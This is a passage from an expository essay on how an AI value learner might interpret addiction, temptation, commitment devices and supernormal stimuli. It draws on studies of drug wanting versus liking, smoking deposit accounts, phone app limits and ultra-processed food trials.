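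The learner should therefore still infer that the man whose pull rose from 3 points to 7 values the pleasure of drinking. But it would be wrong to infer that he values that pleasure more than twice as much as he did at 25.

### Relief from withdrawal or distress

A much older explanation is that addicts take drugs to stop feeling bad. In opponent-process theory, a drug first produces a pleasant effect, and the body responds with an unpleasant one that restores balance. With repeated use, the unpleasant response grows and lasts longer while the original effect stays the same. The user feels less pleasure on the drug and more distress when it wears off, and takes it again to relieve the distress. The neuroscientist George Koob and his colleagues later attributed the distress partly to a stress chemical, corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF).

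If this explains the man's drinking, the extra 4 points represent relief, which he does value. They also fit hedonism, because relief is an escape from pain. But a learner should record that he values relief rather than alcohol, because the difference affects what an assistant should do. Pouring him a drink would relieve him tonight but strengthen the unpleasant response, while treating his withdrawal would remove most of his reason to drink.

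Robinson and Berridge agree that many people use drugs for relief, but they deny that relief is the main cause of addiction. Cocaine can be highly addictive even though withdrawal is often mild and short, and people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. A steady loss of nicotine doesn't explain that timing well.

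The evidence on CRF is also ambiguous. In *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward*, rats that received CRF in one part of the brain roughly doubled their lever pressing for about a minute whenever they heard a sound associated with sugar, then returned to their usual rate. If CRF had simply made them miserable, they should have worked harder between the sounds too. Other rats sought out this kind of CRF stimulation. CRF, which relief theorists associate with distress, may therefore sometimes produce wanting instead.

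*Real-Time Assessment of Alcohol Reward, Stimulation, and Negative Affect* (2025) tested the idea that people with alcohol use disorder drink to relieve bad feelings. Its 221 participants answered questions on their phones during the first three hours of an ordinary drinking occasion and of an occasion without alcohol. Those with the disorder had an average of 8.5 drinks, compared with 3.7 for the others. They reported strong stimulation and enjoyment for most of the drinking occasion, even if they also had depression. Alcohol also eased their bad feelings, but this effect was smaller than the effect on stimulation and enjoyment, and no greater than in other drinkers.

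That is good evidence that pleasure remains important even for heavy drinkers who are prone to low moods. But everyone in the study was between 21 and 35, nobody was trying to stop, and nearly half of those with the disorder had a mild form of it. The questions also covered only evenings, so the study would have missed an older drinker who drinks in the morning to stop shaking. *Drinking motives among patients with alcohol use disorder* followed patients who were on average just over 50, and throughout two years they too rated enhancing good feelings above coping with bad ones as a reason to drink. Their anxiety and depression were mild, so the relief account may still be right about people with worse symptoms.

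### Drug use as a purposeful choice

The psychologist Gene Heyman and the philosopher Hanna Pickard argue that drug use in addiction is often a choice made for reasons. Heyman emphasizes that most addicts quit by their mid-thirties, often without treatment, and that money, fear of arrest and the demands of parenthood affect how much they use. Pickard emphasizes what drugs do for people, which may include making misery bearable or giving them company and an identity.

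Reward programs for abstinence suggest that other incentives can compete with a craving for cocaine. In a 1994 trial led by the psychologist Stephen Higgins, cocaine users who earned vouchers for drug-free urine samples stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row. Those who had the same treatment without vouchers averaged 6 weeks.

Animals also often turn down drugs when they can choose something else. Magalie Lenoir and colleagues reported in 2007 that 94 percent of their rats preferred saccharin-sweetened water to intravenous cocaine, and that sensitizing rats to cocaine didn't remove the preference. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues found that rats with long experience of methamphetamine nearly always preferred access to another rat, unless they had to wait for it or received a shock along with it.

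A learner that observed a rat alone with a cocaine lever would assign cocaine a high value, because the rat's only alternative would be doing nothing. The same could happen with a person who has no job and whose only friends are drug users. If Heyman and Pickard are right, the man's extra 4 points may reflect the company at the bar, and an assistant that found him company elsewhere could expect him to drink less.

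But an animal's choice between two rewards doesn't show which one it likes more. When researchers paired amygdala stimulation with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and when they paired it with cocaine, rats did the reverse. Robinson and Berridge can also reply that most users never become sensitized enough to be addicted. They cite estimates that only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and accept that ordinary reasons may fully explain much of everyone else's drug use. The rats that chose saccharin might resemble this majority, although that doesn't explain why sensitized rats chose it too.

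### Both chosen and compulsive

Some researchers think behavior can be both chosen and compulsive. A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash her hands deliberately, and in therapy she can learn to delay washing for longer and longer. Clinicians still call the washing compulsive, because she feels driven to do it and finds it hard to resist.

Robinson and Berridge describe addiction in similar terms. In their view, an addict does choose, but excessive wanting distorts the choice. They contrast this with Aristotle's example of a man carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to his own movement, and compare the addict to a starving person, who can refuse food for a while but finds this harder and harder.

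Someone could resist nearly every temptation and still relapse. Suppose a woman who has given up cocaine meets 100 cues in a year and has a 98 percent chance of resisting each one. If the chances are independent, her chance of getting through the year without using is only 13 percent (0.98 to the 100th power). If vouchers raise her chance of resisting each cue to 99.5 percent, her chance of getting through the year rises to 61 percent. Vouchers can therefore work well even on people whose cravings are compulsive in this sense, so Higgins's trial doesn't refute this view.

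On this view, a learner should treat her 98 refusals as better evidence of what she values than her two lapses. It should still give the lapses some weight, because some of the urge may come from pleasure or relief. It would need other evidence, such as her own reports, to estimate how much.

### Gambling and phone checking

Some gamblers show the same pattern, though they take no drug. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* links wanting to the anticipation of a reward and liking to the evaluation of the outcome. A person can therefore strongly want the next spin of a slot machine without much enjoying the result.

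Some of the best evidence comes from a side effect of Parkinson's drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45 percent of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Other patients crave far more of their dopamine medication than prescribed, but don't like it more than patients without the craving do. A learner that saw a patient start gambling after a change of prescription would be wrong to conclude that she had come to love gambling.

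Uncertainty about a reward may strengthen the urge to seek it. Rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts food half the time than to one that predicts it every time. Phones deliver interesting messages unpredictably, much as slot machines pay out unpredictably, so the same effect might explain some phone checking, but that extends a result about rats and food to people and phones. In more direct evidence, Niklas Ihssen and Michael Wadsley found in 2021 that how much people wanted to use social networks predicted how often they checked them, while how much they liked using them did not. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that wanting causes the checking.

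Some phone checking may be habit, with little wanting or liking behind it. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking at the time. A value learner should infer almost nothing about what a person values from an absent-minded glance at a phone. Habit explains much less of the behavior of an addict who has to find money and a dealer every day, and it probably explains less of two and a half hours of scrolling than of a glance.

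Wanting depends on cues, so a learner can estimate part of it by comparing behavior with and without them. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reports that injecting amphetamine into one part of rats' brains made them work harder for sugar only while the cue for sugar was present.

Suppose that the woman who scrolls on 80 nights out of 100 does so on only 40 when her phone is in a drawer beside her chair. With β = 1, the learner's estimate goes from 1.39 points in favor of scrolling to 0.41 in favor of the book (ln 40/60), so seeing the phone adds about 1.8 points, though the effort of opening the drawer may account for a little of that. The comparison measures the effect of seeing the phone, but the learner still has to assume that the evenings without it in view are a better guide to what she values.

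### Pleasure in ordinary treats

Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought wanting and liking necessarily went together, an easy mistake because they usually do. Researchers separated the two with toxins, mutations, drugs and brain stimulation. Without such interventions, people usually enjoy what they want, as when they eat a donut.

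Everyday pleasure-seeking is therefore still good evidence that pleasure is one of the things people value, which agrees with the survey by Benjamin and colleagues. How much a learner should infer depends on how closely a person's choices follow her enjoyment. Someone who eats dessert only when it is good gives better evidence of valuing pleasure than someone who always finishes it, and much better evidence than someone who presses a lever 3,000 times for a dose she can't feel.

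## Whether commitment devices and self-exclusion show what people really want

Some people deliberately make it harder for themselves to give in to temptation, for example by giving a friend money to keep if they smoke or by asking a casino to refuse them entry. A value learner that observes people only when a cigarette or a phone is within reach can't distinguish how much the thing tempts them from how much they value it. The choices people make in advance about which options they will face later may help it tell the two apart.

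Peysakhovich gives the example of paying a personal trainer to get you out of bed at six in the morning. A rational agent would never do this, because she could just follow the plan she made the day before. Gruber and Köszegi make the same point about smokers, describing an experiment in which people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked beyond a daily limit. For a smoker with consistent preferences, the threat of losing a dollar adds nothing if she has decided to stay under the limit, and she only loses money if she has decided to exceed it. Becker and Murphy's consistent planner therefore has no use for such a device, but someone who expects to be tempted does.

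### Asking a day ahead

The woman with the phone and the novel scrolls on 80 nights out of 100 when both are at hand. Suppose that a learner also asks her to choose a day ahead for another 100 evenings, that her choice is binding, and that she picks the book 70 times. With β = 1, and no temptation a day in advance, the learner can now estimate two numbers:

v(book) − v(scrolling) = ln(70 ÷ 30) = 0.85

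temptation = ln(80 ÷ 20) + ln(70 ÷ 30) = 2.23

The standard errors are about 0.22 and 0.33, so neither figure is likely to be zero. In the earlier version of the example, the learner had to assume that temptation was worth 2 points, but here it can estimate that value from her choices.

But the estimate holds only if the learner assumes that her day-ahead choices show what she really wants. If it assumes this of her evening choices instead, scrolling is worth 1.39 points more to her than the book, and something distorts her day-ahead choices by 2.23 points in the book's favor. She may like to think of herself as a reader, or forget how tired she will be by nine o'clock. This account fits all 200 choices as well as the first one does.

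Her day-ahead choices must also have real consequences. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2024) had workers divide 360 small counting tasks between two workdays a week apart. They chose two days before the first workday and again that day. When workers knew that their same-day choice would take effect, they gave next week's work only 58 percent of the weight of today's, a strong present bias. When each choice had a one in ten chance of taking effect, Reddinger found no significant bias. A learner that relies on hypothetical questions, or on choices that probably won't take effect, could therefore miss much of the temptation.

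### What a choice among menus adds

If the woman picks the book on Monday and the phone on Tuesday, she may have changed her mind. A change of mind is a weaker explanation if she asks on Monday not to have the phone at all.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, developed the model that Milli's thesis later used. In this model, the woman's wish not to have the phone shows that it tempts her, and a further comparison shows whether she would give in. In the earlier example, an evening with only the book is worth 3 points to her, and one with only the phone is worth 1.

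| Pull of the phone | Value of an evening with both | What she does with both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Reads without effort |
| 1 | 2 | Reads, but has to resist the phone |
| 4 | 1 | Scrolls |

If an evening with both the book and the phone is no better for her than an evening with only the phone, she expects to scroll. If it falls strictly between an evening with only the book and an evening with only the phone, she expects to resist scrolling and to find that tiring. The learner can measure how tiring by offering her gambles. In the middle row, an evening with both is as good for her as a coin toss between the other two evenings.

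The method assumes what Gul and Pesendorfer call set betweenness: if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she can't like a menu that combines them more than A or less than B. They acknowledge that this could fail if temptations add up. For example, someone who can ignore one app might be unable to ignore forty. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that the assumption is too restrictive as a test of who is tempted.

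Even a perfect record of a woman's choices among menus of options wouldn't settle whether leaving her phone at work makes her better off. In a 1955 model, the economist Robert Strotz treated a person as having different preferences at different times. Under this model, leaving the phone at work satisfies her morning preferences but frustrates her evening ones, so an assistant can't say that she is better off overall. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her preferences never change, but resisting temptation takes effort. Removing the phone spares her that effort and makes her unambiguously better off.

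Yet the two models predict the same behavior when a temptation is too strong to resist. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) say in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* that, in finite settings, their approach can reproduce all the behavior that the time-inconsistent models generate. Her wish to leave the phone at work is therefore good evidence that she foresees a conflict, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should follow what she wants in the morning or what she wants at night.

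### Deposits, breath tests and phone limits

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, worked with a bank in the Philippines to test a savings account for smokers. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered the account to a randomly chosen group of them. For six months, customers could deposit money but not withdraw it. They then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, the bank returned the money without interest, and if they failed, it gave the money to charity.

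Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 (11 percent) signed up. They deposited about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in the same six months. The researchers tested people again at twelve months, at short notice and with no deposits at stake. The comparison included everyone who had received the offer, whether or not they had signed up, so the result doesn't depend on signers being unusually keen to quit. The pass rate was 9 to 15 percent in the control group, and the offer raised it by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, a large effect given how few people signed up. But the estimates are only about twice their standard errors, and more than a third of people in the study's largest wave missed the later test because the bank failed to reach them.

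Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, offered a choice that is easier to interpret. For three weeks, 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, visited an office each evening and took a breath test. Some of them could choose their pay for the following week, either 60 rupees a visit if they had been drinking and 120 if they were sober, or a fixed amount regardless of the test result.

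When the fixed payment was 90 rupees, choosing the sobriety option proved little, because anyone who expected to be sober more than half the time would earn more from it. At 120 rupees, the sobriety option could never pay more than the fixed amount, and about half of the men still chose it. At 150 rupees, about a third chose it, giving up at least 30 rupees a visit, a tenth of a typical day's income, to have a reason not to drink.

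The incentives raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, but their total drinking hardly changed. Most of those who responded moved their drinking to later in the day. A learner could infer that they valued staying sober until the evening. It couldn't tell from the contract alone whether they wanted to drink less overall, because the contract didn't cover what they drank after the test. In interviews, though, many of them said they wanted to cut down.

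Men with lower blood alcohol when they chose were more likely to pick the sobriety option. Alcohol may have changed what the others wanted, but Schilbach notes that the incentives may have worked better for men who were already arriving sober. A learner could distinguish these explanations by asking the same man both drunk and sober.

Phone limits attracted far more people than deposits did. Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and let a random group set daily limits on individual apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit once they reached it. Although nobody was paid to use the feature, 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. The feature cut the group's use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks.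 On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues start from those 22 minutes to estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use. They assume that the limits removed people's self-control problems completely, which is conservative, since some people surely set their limits too high. They then add the effect of habit: someone who scrolls less this week wants to scroll a little less next week, so in their model the reduction grows until it reaches 48 minutes a day. The 22 minutes come directly from the experiment, but the 48 minutes also depend on how they model habits. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect that the limit feature alone would have reduced use by less.

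A learner that accepted the 31 percent would still have to treat the other 69 percent of use as wanted. In a 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that a single platform gives Americans $50 billion to more than $300 billion in value a year. An assistant that blocked these apps altogether would probably do most people more harm than good.

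The brief also reports that the limits had no significant effect on happiness or life satisfaction, so people valued a tool that didn't make them measurably happier. They may have wanted something else from it, such as better concentration, which improved when people used their phones less. A hedonist could reply that a change of 22 minutes a day is too small to show up in a happiness survey.

### Bans on gambling and drugs that reduce appetite

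Many casinos and betting sites let customers ban themselves for months or years, and customers usually can't cancel the ban early. A gambler who could count on sticking to a decision to stop would gain nothing from a ban, so signing up is good evidence that a customer expects to struggle. But someone may sign up an hour after losing her rent money, when her wish never to gamble again could be as short-lived as her wish to place the bet. A value learner should give more weight to a ban she requests on an ordinary day, and more still to one she renews when it expires.

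Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make going without less unpleasant, from self-control devices, which make indulging less rewarding. Disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol, is a self-control device. Drugs that reduce appetite, such as semaglutide, are closer to quitting aids, so they provide a different kind of evidence. A person with perfectly consistent preferences might take one to relieve the discomfort of hunger, just as she might take aspirin for a headache.

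Taking the drug shows that she would rather not have the appetite, at least at its present strength. But it doesn't show that she was making a mistake when she gave in to it, and the same is true of the smoker who would like to lose her craving.

In the menu model, such a drug lowers the pull of an option without removing it. If a pill reduced the phone's pull from 4 to 0, the value of an evening with both the phone and the book would rise from 1 point to 3. The woman would gain as much as she does from leaving the phone at work, and could still answer a call from the hospital. She might pay for the pill after refusing every commitment device. A learner that counted only commitment devices would infer that the phone didn't tempt her.

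If the drug also made food less enjoyable, continuing to take it would show that she was willing to give up some of the pleasure of eating. She might be doing so for her health or her appearance, or because she expected to feel better later. If she stopped, the learner couldn't conclude that she had missed her appetite, because she might have stopped over the cost or the nausea.

### Why people accept or refuse restraints

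Schilbach compared his results with earlier studies. In several of them, researchers measured how many people chose to restrict themselves when doing so was free and how many did when it cost money.

| People | Chose it without a price | Chose it at a price | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| US students scheduling work | 59% | 9% | $0.25 |
| US students in another work task | 48% | 24% | $1 |
| US adults choosing savings accounts | 68% | 72–79% | 1 percent of the return |
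| Kenyan dairy farmers choosing less frequent pay | 91% | 86% | 15 percent of the milk price |
| Chennai rickshaw drivers | About half | About a third | At least 30 rupees a visit |

The first row is awkward for anyone who thinks commitment reveals people's true values. If most of those students had been seriously worried about temptation, 25 cents should not have put them off. Perhaps the stakes were small, or perhaps many of them accepted the restriction only because it was free. Giné and colleagues saw something similar when they offered some smokers free wallet cards with pictures of things such as diseased lungs. More than 99 percent accepted one, but a year later about 6 percent said they were actively using the cards to avoid smoking.

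Mariana Carrera and colleagues raised a more serious doubt when they found demand both for contracts to go to the gym more and for contracts to go less. Temptation could explain why people want help to exercise more, but few people need protection from an urge to exercise too much. Some of the demand therefore probably came from confusion or from a wish to please the researchers, and a learner that treated every contract as evidence of temptation would infer it where there was none.

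Allcott and colleagues reply that this is less likely to explain their own results. Their participants kept their limits for twelve weeks, even though they could at any time have loosened them for the next day, rather than accepting an unfamiliar contract once. People who used the limits also tended to score higher on other measures of self-control problems. The researchers got an even larger estimate of those problems when they based it on how much people valued being paid to use their phones less.

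That is a good defense of the phone limits. Schilbach's case is a little weaker, because he can't rule out that the men chose sobriety to make a good impression. But they made the choice three times over two weeks, at real cost, and demand held steady or rose slightly. Men he had assigned to the incentives were also more likely to choose them afterwards than men who had never tried them. Participants who were confused or merely polite should have lost interest once they saw the cost.

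People can also want fewer options for reasons unrelated to temptation. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, describe a doctor who expects others to judge her with hindsight. An experimental treatment would raise her patients' expected benefit from 6 to 6.5, because she would use it only when the test results favored it. But if she has it available and doesn't use it, someone may later ask why. In their example, the doctor's expected payoff is

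- with the experimental treatment available: 6.5 − 3.5K
- without it: 6 − 2K

where K measures how much the scrutiny bothers her. If K is more than a third, she prefers not to have the treatment, even though she would have used it well. Cheung and Wang note that the scrutiny may also be internal, in the form of regret. The woman with the novel might leave her phone at work for a similar reason, because nobody can blame her for ignoring a message she couldn't have seen.

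Their model suggests a way to tell the motives apart, because scrutiny gives people no reason to remove an option that could never turn out to be the best. If the woman pays to delete a game that she considers a waste of time whatever happens, temptation is the more likely explanation. If she objects only to having her messages available, the learner should consider fear of blame.

People may also restrict themselves because of others. Giné and colleagues point out that a locked savings account can protect money from a spouse or relatives. One of the smokers they interviewed opened his account because his wife had cancer and he wanted to save for her medicine.

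Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Naive people see no need for protection, and Schilbach cites the economist David Laibson for the view that this often reduces demand for commitment. But even a sophisticated person may refuse because she needs flexibility. With a pull of 4, the woman gains 2 points by leaving her phone at work on an ordinary evening. Suppose her father needs to reach her on some evenings, and she loses 10 points if she doesn't have the phone then. If this happens on more than one evening in six, she is better off keeping the phone, even though she will scroll on the other evenings.

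Temptation can also affect the decision to commit. In Peysakhovich's model, the conflict over tomorrow's lunch begins today, because the part of the person that wants a donut would rather not have kale available. Someone may therefore refuse a restriction because of the temptation it was meant to control. A learner would then be wrong to treat her refusal as her calm judgment.

### People who commit and then relapse

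Of the 83 smokers who opened an account in the Philippines, 54 failed the test at six months and lost their money. Only 14 of the 29 who passed also passed at twelve months. One woman quit for a year and then relapsed. She worked in a smoky bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, and she told the researchers that the fear of losing her savings had helped her resist until the program ended.

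When these smokers lit up with their own money at stake, they showed that the pull of smoking was stronger than the penalty at that moment. A skeptic could say they also showed what they really wanted, but people who commit because they expect to be tempted should sometimes fail, or they wouldn't have needed the commitment. Similarly, when a banned gambler looks for an unlicensed site, her effort is evidence that the pull is strong, which she and the skeptic already agree on.

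The deposits are more informative than the failures themselves. Smokers who eventually passed had deposited about 1,080 pesos on average, while those who failed had deposited about 277. Nearly nine in ten of those who failed had missed three deposits in a row. Many seem to have stopped adding to the penalty early on, when they could still have made it larger, rather than resisting temptation for six months with a large sum at stake and then giving in. Some may have changed their minds about quitting, while others may have expected to fail and stopped depositing to avoid losing more money.

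These two groups may differ in what they do after a relapse. Gruber and Köszegi cite figures from the early 1990s in which the average American smoker tried to quit about every eight and a half months, and 54 percent of serious attempts failed within a week. Someone who keeps trying at that rate hasn't abandoned the goal. If a smoker never tries again, and says when calm that she is content, the learner should give more weight to the view that she prefers to smoke. The bar worker said she tentatively planned to quit in the next year but wasn't sure whether she would open another account.

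### What to infer from signing and from not signing

A learner should usually update much more when someone signs a commitment contract than when someone refuses. Suppose that half of the smokers a bank approaches are tempted and want to stop, and the other half smoke contentedly. If 20 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second sign, 10.5 percent sign overall, close to the actual rate in the Philippines. The learner's credence that a smoker is tempted and wants to stop should rise from 50 percent to 95 percent if she signs, but fall only to 45 percent if she refuses.

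These shares are invented, and the first result depends heavily on them. If 5 percent of the contented smokers signed to be polite, a signature would raise the learner's credence only to 80 percent. But a refusal would still be weak evidence as long as most tempted smokers also refused. In the Philippine study, 72 percent of those who turned down the account said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives. A learner that took their refusal as proof of contentment would ignore what most of them said.

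Even a signed commitment concerns a particular act and doesn't reveal the motive for it. If a smoker puts down a deposit to help her give up cigarettes, the learner has good reason to lower its estimate of how much she values smoking. She may have done so because she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, or because she expects a healthy old age to be more pleasant than a sick one. The second motive is compatible with hedonism, and the learner can't distinguish it from the first by the size of the deposit.

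Commitment devices are least informative about naive people, who need them but don't realize it, and contented people, who don't need them. Both groups refuse the devices, but an assistant should treat them very differently. The contented group may be large. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, about 42 percent expressed no wish to change how much they used their phones, and for 22 percent, self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes of use a day. The study covered only adults, so its results don't establish how many teenagers would accept or need a limit.

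A learner could distinguish these groups better by asking people to predict their own behavior. Allcott and colleagues did this and found that people who had neither limits nor payments underestimated their later use by about 4 percent on average. That average error is small, but a few people could still be badly wrong. If the woman says on Sunday that she will scroll for three hours that week, and she repeatedly scrolls for ten, the learner has evidence of naivety that it could not have gotten from a contract. If she predicts ten hours, scrolls for ten and has no complaints, the learner has little reason to hide her phone.

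## Whether people want the substitute or the thing it imitates

A value learner may correctly infer that a woman wants to scroll through social media but not what she wants from it. Her feed is full of smiling faces, jokes and gossip, which for most of human history meant that other people were nearby. If she wants company, an assistant should help her see her friends. If she wants the faces and jokes themselves, a better feed would be enough. If she wants only the pleasure they give her, the assistant could replace them with anything else that pleases her as much.

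### Eggs, beaks and a red rod

In the 1930s, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that animals often prefer an exaggerated copy to the real thing. As the psychologist Deirdre Barrett recounts in *Supernormal Stimuli*, birds that lay small, pale blue eggs with grey speckles preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots. Male stickleback fish ignored a real male to fight a dummy with a redder belly. Tinbergen called such copies supernormal stimuli because they trigger an evolved response more strongly than the natural stimulus does.

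Different features matter to different animals. Tinbergen's student Gerard Baerends decorated about two hundred fake eggs and tested them on gulls. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls hardly cared about spots or color, but they worked hard to retrieve a big egg with rounded edges.

Tinbergen's best-known subjects were gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. He reported that they preferred red spots, but in his original data they pecked more at a black one. He attributed this to showing the red-spotted model more often than the others, and corrected his figures without repeating the test. In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues ran the test with both unequal and equal showings and confirmed his explanation. The chicks pecked most at red only when they saw all the models equally often, because they lost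 interest in a model they saw too much.

Gull chicks peck faster at a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip than at a model of an adult's head. Tinbergen thought the rod resembled the parent's bill as a chick sees it from below. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this and found little support. The chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped like the rod, which suggests they may have mistaken the rod for something like a worm. Ross-Smith also cites an earlier study in which chicks called to models of heads but were fairly quiet with rods. Ross-Smith couldn't rule out that the preference is an accident of the chicks' nervous systems.

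So even researchers who controlled everything a day-old gull saw could not be sure what the dummy was a substitute for. They also didn't show that the animals enjoyed the dummies, since an animal can come to want something more without liking it more.

### From plaster eggs to soft drinks

Barrett argues that people make supernormal stimuli for themselves, such as sugary drinks, French fries, pornography and stuffed animals with huge eyes. In a 2010 interview, *Supernormal Stimuli – A close-up*, she compares a sitcom's laugh track to real friends dropping by. The Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010) notes that she doesn't think all supernormal stimuli are harmful. But she blames them for much overeating and long hours in front of the television.

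Some of these analogies are better than others. Sweetness is a good one because biologists know a lot about how animals taste sugar and where it occurs in nature. It is harder to say which instinct a sitcom exaggerates, or to test whether it does.

Barrett attributes this to evolutionary mismatch, in which a response that once helped people survive can harm them if their surroundings change much faster than their genes. The response's trigger is a proxy, a cue that once reliably signalled a target. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry. Bitterness is the proxy and poison is the target, and the animal survives without knowing anything about poison.

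Smith and Tasnádi (2005), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, worked out when such a response would be the best one. In nature, high concentrations of sugar occur only in ripe fruit and raw honey, which also contain vitamins and other nutrients. Their model animal chooses how much to eat of two foods, x and a, to maximize its chance of survival:

P(Cₓ·x + Cₐ·a ≥ k), subject to x + p·a ≤ m

Here Cₓ and Cₐ are the unknown proportions of a scarce nutrient in each food, k is the amount the animal needs, m is the capacity of its gut, and p is the space a unit of food a takes up.

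Suppose that p is 1, the animal has room for 10 units of food and needs 1 unit of the nutrient, and the nutrient is equally likely to make up any share of each food from 0 to 100 percent. Its best diet is 5 units of each food, with a 2 percent risk of death. Now suppose that food a is sweet, and that sweet foods average two-thirds nutrient instead of half. In the case Smith and Tasnádi illustrate, the best diet is then 6.7 units of the sweet food and 3.3 of the other, and the risk of death falls to about 0.2 percent.

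If a factory then makes a sweet food without the nutrient, an animal that still eats 6.7 units of it has only 3.3 units of the other food to live on, and has a 30 percent chance of dying. An animal that ignores sweetness and eats only the other food has a 10 percent chance of dying.

Smith and Tasnádi also explain why a habit would form. Each time the animal finds food that is both sweet and nourishing, it has more reason to expect the same next time, so it should plan to eat more. Becker and Murphy assumed that past consumption makes people want more, whereas Smith and Tasnádi derive this from learning. They call a harmful addiction "a habit acquired under false pretenses", and argue that heroin addiction is one too, because heroin activates the same receptors as the brain's own opioids, which help make food taste good.

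In the model, a choice is harmful if it reduces survival. Someone who eats cake for the taste and dies slightly younger has therefore made a mistake, even if she thinks the taste was worth it. A value learner that used the model to correct her choices would be applying a standard it hadn't learned from her.

### Eating more without reporting more pleasure

If modern food is a supernormal stimulus, people should eat more of it, and perhaps enjoy it more. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) measured both in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*. Twenty adults living in a US research hospital spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, which consists mostly of industrial ingredients and additives, and two weeks on unprocessed food, in random order. The researchers offered each person about twice the calories they needed and let them eat as much as they liked. They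 designed the two sets of meals to contain similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt.

People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet, though about the same amount of sugar. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 on the other. But their ratings of how pleasant the meals were differed by only 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. A learner that judged enjoyment by the amount eaten would infer that people enjoyed the ultra-processed meals much more, which their ratings barely support.

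With 20 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in pleasure. Still, Hall and colleagues had other explanations for the extra calories. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had about 85 percent more calories per gram. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) later compared two ultra-processed diets that differed in texture, and found that eating speed had a lasting effect on how much people consumed. Some overeating may therefore be due more to soft food than to strong desire.

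Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, compares Hall's trial with three later ones.

| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Result on ultra-processed food |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | 20 adults | 2 weeks | 508 more calories a day |
| Japan | 9 men | 1 week | About 814 more calories a day |
| England | 55 adults | 8 weeks | Lost 1.05% of body weight, compared with 2.06% |
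| Copenhagen | 43 men | 3 weeks | Gained more weight, whether or not they had excess calories |

Louie objects that the diets in each trial differed in more than processing. In the Copenhagen trial, for example, the unprocessed diet had almost four times as much fiber. The English trial, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), kept both diets close to official advice on healthy eating, and people lost weight on both. Nobody withdrew while eating the ultra-processed diet, but 18 percent withdrew while eating the minimally processed one, even though the food was free and delivered to their homes. That suggests people found the ultra-processed diet easier to stick to. They were also used to it, since ultra-processed food already made up at least half of what they ate.

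### What someone who craves sweets wants

A craving for sweets could be a desire for reproductive success, for nourishment or for the taste.

Natural selection preserved the taste for sweetness because animals that had it left more offspring, but craving cake doesn't imply wanting descendants. Contraception is the clearest evidence that people can have an evolved desire without wanting offspring, because those who use it know sex can lead to pregnancy and take trouble to prevent it. Many people do want children, but they generally want to raise and love them, and some are happy to adopt.

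Nourishment is a more plausible answer to what people want when they crave sweet food. Smith and Tasnádi report that these cravings increase in pregnancy, when the need for vitamin C may also rise, and that pregnant women most often crave fruit and fruit juice. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a reanalysis of Hall's trial, found that people on the unprocessed diet favored fruit and vegetables. Their meals weighed 57 percent more than the ultra-processed meals but contained fewer calories. The reanalysis attributes this to "human nutritional intelligence", but people may simply have liked the fruit.

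Appetite for a taste can vary independently of the need for food. Drugs that block the brain's opioids make tasty food less pleasant to people without reducing the hunger they report. Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Both results suggest that a pleasant taste matters as more than a sign of nourishment.

Diet drinks are better evidence about people, because buyers can read on the label what is missing. Someone who buys one every day knows that it won't feed her, so she isn't mistaking it for fruit. She may want the caffeine or the bubbles too, but many people evidently value sweetness without the calories. She may also care about her health and choose diet drinks to get the taste without the sugar. In that case she values both the taste and being well nourished, and an assistant that looked for a single real object of her craving would miss one of them.

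### Whether a desire survives the facts

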